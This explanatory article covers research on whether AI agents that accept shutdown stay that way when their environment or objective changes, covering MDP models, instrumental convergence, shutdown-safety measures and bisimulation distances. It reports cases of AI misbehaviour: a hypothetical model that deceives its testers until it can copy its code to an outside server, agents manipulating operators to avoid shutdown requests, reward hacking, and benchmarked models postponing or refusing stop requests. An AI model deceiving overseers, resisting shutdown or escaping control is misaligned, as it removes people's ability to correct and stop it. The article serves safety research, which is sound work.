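# Stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents

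## Why an agent that accepts shutdown today might not tomorrow

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions to bring about some result. It seeks power when it acts to gain or keep the ability to reach many different goals, for example by collecting money or computing capacity, or by preventing people from switching it off. The stability of non-power-seeking is the extent to which an agent that does not seek power will still not seek it after its surroundings or objective change.

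Developers train and test agents in one setting and then use them in another. A company may run an agent through ten thousand simulated tasks, send a stop command in each, and see the agent stop every time. Its customers will then give the agent tasks that differ from all ten thousand. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one setting also won't resist it in a similar one. In one scenario the paper describes, tests mislead because a language model reasons that its designers will shut it down if they catch it behaving badly. It gives them exactly the output they want to see until it has the opportunity to copy its code to a server outside their control. An agent with no plan to deceive anyone may also stop during tests only because stopping happened to be the best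 way of reaching its goal there.

### Agents as Markov decision processes

Much of the mathematical work on power-seeking models an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP for a robot that cleans an office at night, the states are the situations the robot may be in, each defined by which room it occupies, how full its battery is and which floors are still dirty. The actions are what it can do, such as driving to the next room, cleaning or returning to its dock. The transition probabilities give the chance of each result when the robot takes a given action in a given state. If it sets off for the kitchen, it might have a 95% chance of arriving and a 5% chance of getting stuck against a chair. The rewards are numbers that score what happens, such as 1 for every step the robot spends cleaning and 0 for any other step.

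The fifth part is the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step it lies in the future. People discount in a similar way when they prefer a payment today to the same payment next year. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today, and with γ = 0.5 it counts for about 0.001. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how agents learn by trial and error, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) say γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, the probability of living for another step, or a mathematical device that keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. The second interpretation is useful here because an agent with a low discount factor behaves as though it had little future to protect.

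A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's policy might be to return to the dock nine times out of ten when its battery is low and to carry on cleaning the tenth time. In this framework the policy is the agent. The value of a policy, from a given starting state, is the average total of discounted rewards that an agent following it will collect:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

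where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on. A robot that earns 1 on every step for ever has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

An optimal policy has the highest attainable value from every state. Real agents rarely achieve this, so Gunter and colleagues work with policies that come close. If Vπ(s) is the value of policy π from state s, and V∗(s) is the highest value any policy attains from there, then π is ε-optimal when Vπ(s) > V∗(s) − ε for every state s. For example, a commuter whose trip home from anywhere in the city takes less than five minutes longer than the fastest route is ε-optimal with ε equal to five minutes. The condition covers every starting point, so a commuter who is quick from the office but gets lost from the railway station doesn't meet it. Many different policies usually do. Someone who knows only that an agent is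 ε-optimal therefore can't tell which of these policies it follows, and can call the agent safe only if all of them are safe.

Gunter and colleagues use near-optimal policies to model highly capable, goal-directed agents of any architecture. They concede that nobody will probably ever build a near-optimal agent for real-world goals, but note that near-optimality may be achievable in restricted settings such as chess.

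The MDP framework is limited because it assumes a fixed policy, a finite number of states and an environment that the agent can observe in full. The first assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because one can count the agent's memory as part of the state. An agent that learns from experience then still follows one fixed rule, which maps what it remembers and sees to what it does. Full observability is a bigger problem when comparing a test with real use. If the agent knows for certain which of the two it is in, it can follow one rule in the test and another outside it, and Gunter and colleagues say that no guarantee is then available.

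### The instrumental convergence argument

The usual reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown is the instrumental convergence argument. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. According to this argument, certain instrumental goals serve nearly all final goals, so agents with very different final goals will pursue the same instrumental ones.

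In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives and argued that they will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that the robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it assigns very low utility to any action that leads to shutdown. It will therefore try to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

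Most later authors quote the instrumental convergence thesis as Bostrom (2012) worded it in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as two separate claims, since something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any such urge, because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want. An agent could have the same kind of reason to stay switched on.

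Survival is one standard case, and it requires only a goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent will still be able to advance that goal later, it has a reason to keep running until then. In an MDP, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so the agent loses any later rewards it could have collected elsewhere.

An agent may also have reason to acquire resources. Omohundro listed space, time, free energy and matter, arguing that more of them helps with almost any goal. Bostrom argued that even a modest goal need not limit how much an agent seeks. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, as long as checking had no downside for it and it had no better alternative.

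The cleaning robot shows how a resource can become worth having even when the robot gets no reward for the resource itself. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step for cleaning. It could instead spend the first step fetching a spare battery from a colleague's desk, get nothing for that step, and then clean faster, for 1.2 per step from then on. Leaving the battery is worth 1/(1 − γ) and taking it is worth 1.2γ/(1 − γ), so taking it is better whenever γ is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets 10.8 by taking the battery and 10 by leaving it. With γ = 0.8, it gets 4.8 and 5, so the best policy is to leave the battery.

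If the argument is right, an agent that does not seek power forgoes something that would help it. One explanation is that its goal is an exception. Omohundro accepted that the drives do not apply to a goal such as turning oneself off, although in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he set such goals aside as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. The more worrying explanation is that the agent cooperates because cooperation is currently the best way to achieve its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. One could perhaps arrange matters so that its best strategy is to promote human welfare. But once it expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour changes at once, even though its goal has not. Omohundro thought barriers would be of little help, since a capable system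 treats a barrier to its goal as another problem to solve.

Testing may not settle whether an agent will keep accepting shutdown. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reconstructs the worry that if most final goals carry a tendency to pursue power, it is hard to be very confident, before an agent is first used in the world, that training has removed the tendency. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be difficult.

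The argument gives a reason to expect that many cooperative agents would stop cooperating in some situation, but it doesn't establish how different that situation would be from their current one. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent turns on people in "a different situation", which could be one the agent will meet next week or one so remote from its actual circumstances that it never arises. Someone deciding whether to use a particular agent mostly needs to know how different that situation is.

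### Changes in the environment and in the objective

Two kinds of change can carry an agent past such a point. In the first, the environment changes while the objective stays the same. New states appear, an action starts to have different consequences, or the agent receives different inputs. For example, the cleaning robot moves to an office with more rooms, or a newly waxed floor makes it slide. A user may phrase a request to a language model slightly differently from the requests in the tests, which changes every later exchange in the conversation.

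In the second case, the objective changes. Developers may alter the rewards, or retrain the system and end up with one that pursues something slightly different. They may also change the discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent's future counts. In the battery example, a robot with γ = 0.83 does best by leaving the battery alone, but one with γ = 0.84 does best by taking it. Some changes to the objective don't affect behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a robot whose γ drops from 0.95 to 0.9 still takes the battery. Omohundro therefore overstated the point when he said in his talk that any change in an agent's utility function (the numerical score it gives to outcomes) will lead to a complete change in its future behaviour. The effect depends on how close the agent was to switching policies before the change.

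The example also shows why near-optimal agents need separate attention. At γ = 0.83, leaving the battery is worth about 5.88 and taking it is worth about 5.86. The best policy is therefore to leave the battery, which is harmless, but a robot whose policy is within 0.1 of the best value could still take it.

Training can also produce an objective that differs from the intended one, without anybody having changed it. In one example Thorstad collects, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward was a poor stand-in for what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward mis-specification. In another of his examples, an agent that learned to open chests with keys came to pursue the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation,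 the agent did well in training while pursuing something other than the intended goal, and the difference became visible only in new surroundings. It mixes the two kinds of change, because the environment changed between training and use, but the harm came from an objective that had been wrong all along.

Thorstad doubts that such cases support the most serious fears about AI. He argues that many of them involve very simple systems, and that broader training should make misgeneralisation rarer and narrower. But it takes less misgeneralisation to make an agent resist shutdown than to cause the catastrophes he has in mind. A learned goal that is only slightly wrong may be enough to make the agent prefer running for one more step to stopping.

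Gunter and colleagues do not model goal misgeneralisation. Their result for near-optimal agents assumes a known reward function, so applying it still requires someone to find out what the agent is optimising. The result could apply even if that function reflects human values badly, provided that it encourages shutdown.

### The stability of one agent and the share of agents that are safe

Whether a particular safe agent stays safe under a small change is a question of local stability, which is separate from the overall prevalence of safe agents among all possible agents.

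The instrumental convergence thesis is mainly about how common certain instrumental goals are among agents with different final goals. Tarsney asks what an agent would do if its final goals were drawn at random, with no outcome more likely than another to receive a high utility. A goal is convergent if a rational agent with such final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The power-seeking theorems of Alexander Turner and others are also about "most" reward functions. Gunter and colleagues instead start with an agent that is already safe, "for perhaps contingent reasons", and ask how far its safety extends.

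We can picture possible agents as points on a map, with the safe ones coloured green. Prevalence is the share of the map that is green, and local stability is the distance from a given green point to the nearest edge of the green area. Neither determines the other. Green might cover only a thousandth of the map but form a single compact patch, so that an agent in the middle could change a good deal and remain safe. If green instead covered 99 per cent of the map but had a fine mesh of unsafe lines running through it, nearly every agent would be safe, but a small change could make any of them unsafe.

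Even if most goals favour power-seeking, a given agent can go on accepting shutdown. But this reassurance covers only changes that leave the agent close to what it was. A developer who trains a new system from scratch, on new data and with new rewards, may get a very different agent. Whether that agent is likely to accept shutdown depends on how common power-seeking is among possible agents and on what the training does to steer the system towards accepting shutdown.

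### What a measure of stability must contain

The central question Gunter and colleagues ask is whether, if an MDP and a policy are safe together, a similar MDP and policy are also safe. They define "safe" and "similar" differently for different agents. For near-optimal agents, an MDP is safe if its best policies lead to shutdown, and two MDPs are similar if their states have similar rewards and similar consequences. For a fixed policy such as a language model, safety means reaching shutdown with high probability, and similarity depends on how close the inputs are in the model's internal numerical representation.

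Measuring stability requires a definition of safety, a distance, and a bound that links them. The bound could be, for instance, a proof that a change of size d lowers the probability of shutdown by at most g(d), where g(d) shrinks to zero as d does. Suppose an agent shuts down in 99.9 per cent of cases in the original setting, and the proven loss is at most 2 percentage points per unit of distance. In a new setting at a distance of 0.1, it must shut down in at least 99.7 per cent of cases. At a distance of 50, the bound still holds but guarantees nothing, because it allows a shutdown probability of zero.

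Such a bound does not always exist. Gunter and colleagues prove stability in two cases, but they also describe a natural case in which an arbitrarily small change produces an agent that never shuts down. They warn that even where their theorems apply, the change they allow may be extremely small, smaller than the difference between a developer's tests and the conditions in which customers will use the agent.

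## Deciding what counts as not seeking power

Power is hard to measure directly. Alexander Turner's formal definition, for example, depends on how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals, which nobody can determine from its behaviour. Gunter and colleagues instead test whether an agent shuts down. An agent that can't act has no power, so they expect a power-seeking agent to avoid shutdown under nearly any definition of power.

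They also argue that if an agent accepts shutdown, that limits the damage it can do. The agent might still seek power in other ways, for example by collecting money, but people could switch it off as soon as they noticed. It would also have no reason to hide its intentions to stay switched on. This argument depends on somebody noticing in time. For example, an agent could empty a bank account in one second and then let itself be switched off, and it would still count as not seeking power.

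### The safe set

In the MDP, shutdown is a "safe set", a set of states that the agent can't leave once it has entered it. In the simplest case the set contains one state, "off". It could also contain states in which the agent has handed control to people for the rest of the run. If an operator interrupts an agent to choose its next action, one can treat the interruption as the end of one run and the operator's choice as the start of another.

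Whoever assesses the agent decides which states belong in the safe set and can attach conditions. Gunter and colleagues suggest counting only states in which the agent shut down within five minutes of starting work, or without creating remote subagents, which are programs that carry on its work elsewhere. The state must then include whatever the condition depends on, so being off after four minutes and being off after six minutes become different states, and only the first is safe. The subagent condition requires a reliable record of everything the agent has started on other machines, which may be difficult to obtain.

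The agent passes the test as long as it doesn't take actions that would let it escape shutdown, even if such actions are available.

### Two measures of safety

For near-optimal agents, Gunter and colleagues call an MDP (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe set within N steps on average from any starting state. If an office robot's MDP is (50, 0.1)-safe, knowing that the robot's policy is 0.1-optimal is enough to conclude that it will shut down within 50 steps on average. Individual runs may take longer. One in ten could last 400 steps, for example, if the other nine averaged about 11.

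A policy with any chance of never shutting down fails, because its average time to shutdown is infinite. That makes the measure too strict for language models. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, and nearly every token has some chance of being next, so the model has a tiny chance of producing almost any output, including one after which it never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues don't want to call every such model unsafe.

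For a fixed policy, the measure is the shutdown probability, the probability that the policy ever reaches the safe set from a given distribution of starting states. To estimate it, a tester draws starting states from the distribution, runs the agent from each until it settles into states it keeps returning to, and counts how often those states are in the safe set.

The choice between the measures depends on what the assessor knows. (N, ε)-safety suits a capable agent whose reward function is known but whose exact policy is not, such as a system that keeps improving after the assessment. Shutdown probability suits a system the assessor can run, and it doesn't require knowing the system's goal. The estimate applies only to the policy tested, so a retrained model needs a new one.

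### The finish-or-idle example

A two-state example shows how the measures behave. The example and its arithmetic are not from Gunter and colleagues. An agent starts in a state called "working", where it has two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to "off". "Idle" gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in "working". Once in "off", the agent receives a reward of 0 forever. "Off" is the only state in the safe set. The discount factor is 0.9.

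Suppose the agent finishes with probability p on each step. Its value V from "working" satisfies

V = p + 0.9(1 − p)V, so V = p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The best policy finishes at once, with p = 1 and V = 1. A 0.1-optimal policy must have a value above 0.9, so p must be above 0.474. An agent that finishes with probability p per step takes 1/p steps on average, so every 0.1-optimal policy averages under 2.12 steps. Since N must be a whole number, the MDP is (3, 0.1)-safe.

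The result depends heavily on ε. With ε = 0.5, p only has to be above 0.091, so the average can be nearly 11 steps. With ε = 1, p can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the average has no upper limit and the MDP isn't safe for any N.

The shutdown probability is 0 when p is zero and 1 for every p above zero, because an agent with the same chance of finishing at each step will eventually finish. An agent with p = 0.01 takes 100 steps on average, but it has the same shutdown probability as an agent that finishes immediately.

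The formula in the paper gives a different answer to this calculation because it leaves out a term. Gunter and colleagues compute the average number of steps to reach the safe set by summing, from k = 1, the probability that the agent is still outside it after k steps. The sum should start from k = 0, since the agent begins outside and needs at least one step to get in. For an agent that always enters on its first step, their sum gives 0 instead of 1. The error doesn't undermine their stability theorem, which depends on the difference between two such sums, because both are one step short and the errors cancel.

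### Passing the test without being safe

Suppose the best policy in an MDP never shuts down, and we change every transition so that the agent has a 1/N chance of landing in the safe set whatever it does. The agent will then get there within N steps on average, so the MDP becomes (N, ε)-safe for every ε, and every policy shuts down with probability 1. With N = 1,000, the change is only a tenth of a percentage point per step.

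The agent is no more willing to stop than before. It will eventually be switched off by chance, as a machine would be by a random power cut, but it still has a 37% chance of being on after 1,000 steps. Gunter and colleagues point out this loophole and accept that a small chance of shutdown at every step is not an adequate safety measure. (N, ε)-safety therefore means little without knowing how much harm the agent could do in N steps.

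Adding a deadline to the safe set closes the loophole. If only a shutdown in the first five steps counts, the random power cut gets the agent into the safe set in 0.5% of runs. But deadlines work poorly with (N, ε)-safety. In the finish-or-idle example, an agent with p = 0.48 is 0.1-optimal and misses a five-step deadline in about 4% of runs. In those runs it is switched off too late and never enters the safe set, so its average time to reach the set is infinite and the MDP fails for every N. With a deadline, the probability of shutting down in time, here about 96%, is more useful than the average time.

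An agent can also resist for a while and then shut down. Both of Gunter and colleagues' measures treat three steps of ignoring an operator the same as three steps of ordinary work. Language models sometimes do delay stopping. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of software tasks and let seven models respond. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature. In one case the model Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed anyway, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems, models failed to comply only 0.8% of the time, and in about one in seven of those responses the model said it was nearly finished as its reason. A model that stops one step later would count as safe on both measures. The experiment covered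 only the immediate response, so it doesn't show how many of the models would have stopped soon afterwards.

The test can also fail a harmless agent. A program that runs until an operator tells it to stop, and then stops at once, never reaches the safe set if nobody tells it to stop. One remedy is to use only starting states in which a request to stop has just arrived, so that the number of steps measures the delay in obeying. But an agent that prevents its operator from making a request will never be in one of those starting states. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their experiment, where an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant.

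### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose a stricter condition that covers both delay and prevention. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to shut down, or open a new chat window when asked to. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, the agent acts again, and then it either shuts down or doesn't. The outcome has some utility for the human, with zero as neutral. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets the three conditions they call obedience, vigilance and caution.

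Obedience means that if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where the human would not make the request. Obedience rules out temporary resistance. It also rules out leaving subagents running, because Carey and Everitt count the agent as shut down only when its subagents are too.

The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect a better outcome from shutdown than from letting the agent continue. An agent fails this condition if it uses threats, lies or silence to avoid a shutdown request it should receive.

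Caution means that shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero. Without this requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, if a hospital came to depend on an agent so much that switching it off would kill patients, a vigilant human might never ask it to shut down.

Together the conditions guarantee that, on average, the agent does not leave the human worse off than neutral. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping would leave the human no worse off than neutral on average.

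Even these three conditions don't exclude every kind of power-seeking. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing capacity. Its overall effect is positive, so a vigilant human need not request shutdown, and the agent can satisfy all three conditions while gaining power.

The conditions are hard to verify. Obedience is the easiest to test, since a tester can send requests and observe the agent's response without looking inside it. Even so, Biyani and colleagues needed 63,000 evaluations to cover seven models, six wordings of the request and three sets of software tasks. No finite number of trials can establish a probability of exactly 1, and the tester also has to decide what counts as shutdown. For a system that controls an electricity network, cutting the power at once could be dangerous.

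The difficulty is more fundamental for vigilance and caution, because both definitions contain the human's true utility function. Anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for one that takes instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, or rewarding them for actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short because vigilance must hold with probability 1.

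Shutdown instructability also requires constant supervision. Carey and Everitt consider a less demanding alternative, shutdown alignment, under which the agent must shut down whenever the human would be better off if it did, whether or not anyone asks. An agent could satisfy this by working out what the human wants while ignoring their instructions. But shutdown alignment can fail the human when their wishes change. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, a shutdown-aligned agent manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, which happens to serve the user's original interests. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour gives a utility of −1, whereas shutting down would have given 0.

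### Competing definitions of the shutdown problem

Researchers also disagree about which behaviour is desirable. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. On their account, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to turn it off, doesn't try to deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control over any new agents it creates. Showing that an agent isn't trying to deceive its programmers requires evidence about its intentions, whereas shutdown instructability depends only on behaviour and its consequences.

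*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a narrower definition. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out an agent that is safe because it does nothing useful. Gunter and colleagues' test allows such an agent, and they mention a design by Martin, Everitt and Hutter in which every state except shutdown has a negative reward, so the agent heads for shutdown immediately.

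Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown, among other changes to his definition, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose agents whose goal is to be shut down. The standing objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. It could threaten them and still pass the simple test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes an intermediate position: the agent must never block shutdown when it is called for and never cause it when it isn't. This would allow the agent to encourage shutdown in Thorstad's catastrophe case, but a tester would have to know which cases call for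 shutdown.

Thorstad also replaces the button with any request. This fits language models better, but it raises the question of whose requests count. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown messages in files and query results that models read during their tasks. The right response was to carry on, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B never stopped, but on the same benchmark it also failed to comply with 47.5% of direct, unsigned requests. When Biyani and colleagues gave it a way to check signatures, its failure rate fell to 11.7%. A test of obedience can therefore mislead unless the agent has a way to tell its operator from a stranger.

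Thorstad's largest change is to limit when the requirement applies. He is interested in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, so he requires an agent to accept shutdown, and not try to prevent requests for it, only when its actions would otherwise lead to such a catastrophe. An agent that finished a spreadsheet before obeying could still meet this requirement. This avoids treating trivial resistance as evidence of extreme danger, but the requirement is very hard to test because nobody can safely put an agent in those circumstances. Thorstad discounts one well-known shutdown experiment partly because the models in it could do no significant harm, and the same objection applies to nearly any experiment that is safe to run. Evidence would have to come from simulations or milder cases, and someone would then need to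 show that the agent would behave the same way when a catastrophe was possible.

Gunter and colleagues prove stability only for their simpler test, and suggest extending the results to shutdown instructability as future work. The extension would have to cover changes in people as well as in the environment, because an agent is shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular human. An agent could fail the condition without any change in its policy if a less attentive supervisor took over.

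## Measuring how far the environment has changed

Measuring stability requires both a definition of safety and a distance between the old environment and the new one. Gunter and colleagues pair their two safety measures with different distances, using the bisimulation distance for (N, ε)-safety and the on-policy distance for the shutdown probability.

Comparing two environments state by state doesn't work well, because the same environment can have many descriptions. Suppose someone adds the colour of the walls to the description of the cleaning robot's office. Every state splits into several, but the robot's available actions and rewards stay the same. A useful measure should therefore give a distance of zero between the two descriptions.

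### Bisimulation distance

Bisimulation, an idea from the theory of concurrent programs, compares states by what can happen from them. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This definition is circular, so in practice one starts with all states in a single group and keeps splitting groups until the states in each have the same rewards and probabilities. A kitchen with blue walls and the same kitchen with white walls end up in one group.

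Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which they first presented in 2004, argued that this is too strict. Take two states that pay nothing themselves but lead to a rewarding state, one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.501. They aren't bisimilar, although an agent has almost the same prospects in either. Transition probabilities usually come from measurements or estimates, so a tiny error can separate states that are really equivalent. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance:

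d(s, t) = max over actions a of { c_R·|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T·W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) }

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next states. The weights c_R and c_T set how much immediate rewards and later consequences count. Gunter and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, with c_T at least as large as the discount factor γ. The formula uses the action with the largest sum, so two states are close only if they are close under every action.

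W is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a kilogram of sand spread over the states, W is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, where work is the mass of sand moved times the distance between the states. Moving 5% of the sand between states 0.1 apart takes 0.005 units of work.

That cost depends on d, which the formula is supposed to define, but a d that satisfies the formula does exist and can be found by repeatedly updating a guess. If two tables of guessed distances differ by at most x in any entry, putting both through the right-hand side of the formula gives new tables that differ by at most c_T·x, because the reward terms are the same for both and the W terms differ by at most x. With c_T = 0.9, each round shrinks the largest difference by at least a tenth, so every starting guess leads to the same final table. If rewards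 lie between 0 and 1 and the first guess is zero everywhere, the error after n rounds is at most c_Tⁿ, so 44 rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

In the finish-or-idle example, let c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9. The arithmetic on this example is again not from the papers. Under "finish", the reward is 1 in "working" and 0 in "off", and both states lead to "off", so the sum is 0.1. Under "idle", the reward is 0 in both states and each leads back to itself, so the sum is 0.9 times the unknown distance. The distance must equal the larger of the two sums, so it is 0.1.

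Ferns and colleagues proved that the best attainable values of two states differ by at most d/c_R. For "working" and "off" this limit is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which equals the difference between their values of 1 and 0.

### From states to whole environments

*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) extends the formula to states of different MDPs. The formula keeps the same form, but takes the rewards and probabilities for s from the first MDP and those for t from the second. The two MDPs need matching actions. Song and colleagues also require them to describe states with the same variables and to give equal rewards for reaching the same goals. Gunter and colleagues drop these last two conditions, so they can compare MDPs with different rewards.

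The Hausdorff distance combines the distances between states into a single distance between two MDPs. It is the largest distance from any state in either MDP to the closest state in the other. If it is 0.02, every state in either MDP is within 0.02 of some state in the other. The measure doesn't require specifying in advance which states correspond, and the two MDPs can have different numbers of states.

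Suppose a second version of finish-or-idle gives a small reward r for each step of idling. Under "idle", the two "working" states differ by r in reward and each leads back to itself, so the distance d between them satisfies d = 0.1r + 0.9d, which gives d = r. Starting from zero, the calculation gives 0.1r after one round, 0.19r after two and about 0.65r after ten. The two "off" states are identical, so the distance between the MDPs is r.

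Only the rewards differ between these two versions. The bisimulation distance therefore reflects changes in the objective as well as in the environment, and an assessor can't tell from the distance alone which of the two changed. The formula contains c_T but not γ, so an assessor has to treat a change in the discount factor separately.

In a third version, "finish" still gives a reward of 1 but leaves the agent in "working" 5% of the time. Matching the original requires moving 5% of the probability between "off" and "working", which are about 0.1 apart. After weighting, the distance from the original is a little under 0.005.

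A single unusual state can determine the Hausdorff distance. Song and colleagues compare a four-square maze with the same maze with one square blocked. The extra square in the open maze is 20 away from every state of the blocked maze, so the distance between the mazes is 20, although the remaining squares all have counterparts within 10. Song and colleagues therefore also offer an average, the Wasserstein distance between uniform distributions over the states of each MDP, which is 8.75 for the mazes.

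They wanted to find old tasks that could help an agent learn a new one, and an average works well for that. An average is riskier when the concern is safety, because in an environment with a million states, a new state in which the agent can disable its off switch would carry only a millionth of the weight. The Hausdorff distance, which Gunter and colleagues use, is not an average, so one such state can make it large. But it stays small if the new state closely resembles "off" except that the agent can leave it, so their theorem for near-optimal agents needs a separate condition to exclude that case.

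### The arbitrary scale of rewards

Doubling every reward in an MDP leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it changes the bisimulation distance. Finish-or-idle and its doubled version are 0.1 apart, as far as "working" is from "off". The distance also depends on the weight c_R. With c_R = 1, which some papers use, "working" and "off" are 1 apart instead of 0.1. A distance is therefore informative only when compared with others that use the same weights and reward scale.

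Gunter and colleagues suggest correcting for this by multiplying the first reward function by a number h between 0 and 1 and the second by 1 − h, choosing the h that brings the two MDPs closest together. In the doubled example, h is 2/3, which makes the reward for finishing 2/3 in both versions and reduces the distance to zero. They warn that the best h may be 0 or 1, in which case one of the reward functions becomes zero everywhere and the comparison means little.

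The repair also fails when someone adds a constant to every reward. If both actions give 0.01 more reward in both states of finish-or-idle, all policies gain equally, so the agent has no reason to act differently. But the distance from the original is still 0.01, and no choice of h reduces it to zero.

### Computing the distance

Each round of the calculation solves a sand-moving problem for every action and every pair of states. Song and colleagues give the worst-case running time, for accuracy η, as

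O(|A|·|S₁|²·|S₂|²·(|S₁| + |S₂|)·log(|S₁| + |S₂|)·⌈ln η / ln c_T⌉)

where |A| is the number of actions and |S₁| and |S₂| are the numbers of states. The last factor is the number of rounds. (Gunter and colleagues print c_T in place of ln c_T, which would make the number of rounds negative.) Doubling the number of states in both MDPs makes the calculation more than 32 times as long. For two MDPs with 1,000 states and ten actions each, an accuracy of 0.01 with c_T = 0.9 takes on the order of 10¹⁹ operations. If every action has a certain outcome, there is no sand to divide, and the figure falls to about 4 × 10⁸.

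Ferns and colleagues also tried a version that ran 100 to 10,000 times faster in their experiments. It counts any shift of probability between non-bisimilar states in full, however similar the states are. At high discount factors, though, it was much less useful for grouping similar states on a small grid. As they relaxed the tolerance, it went abruptly from grouping no states to putting all of them in one group.

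Recent work has improved the theory of these distances more than the speed of computing them. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves that distances between MDPs obey the triangle inequality. For example, if a simulator is within 0.02 of the test environment and within 0.03 of the real one, the test and real environments are within 0.05 of each other. Gunter and colleagues had stated the same inequality, but their proof assumes it when comparing probability distributions. Tao and colleagues avoid this assumption by proving the inequality for each round of the recursion in turn.

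They also give a bound that needs no recursion when two MDPs share their states and actions. With c_R = 1 and c_T = γ, each state lies no further from its counterpart than

1/(1 − γ) · max { |R₁ − R₂| + γR̄/(1 − γ) · TV(P₁, P₂) }

The maximum runs over all states and actions. R̄ is the largest difference in reward between any state of one MDP and any state of the other under the same action. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. After rescaling to c_R = 0.1, the bound for the version of finish-or-idle that rewards idling is r, which equals the true distance. For the version in which "finish" fails 5% of the time, the bound is 0.45, almost a hundred times the true distance. The bound is therefore a quick check for changed rewards but can be very loose for changed transitions.

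Another of their results bounds how much reward a policy loses when it moves to a new MDP. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20 times the distance plus 19 times whatever the policy already lost in the old MDP. This bound always held in trials on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, while the earlier measure from Song and colleagues did not reliably limit the loss. But an agent that loses little reward may still fail to shut down. If idling pays 0.1 per step in finish-or-idle, an agent that idles forever earns as much as one that finishes at once.

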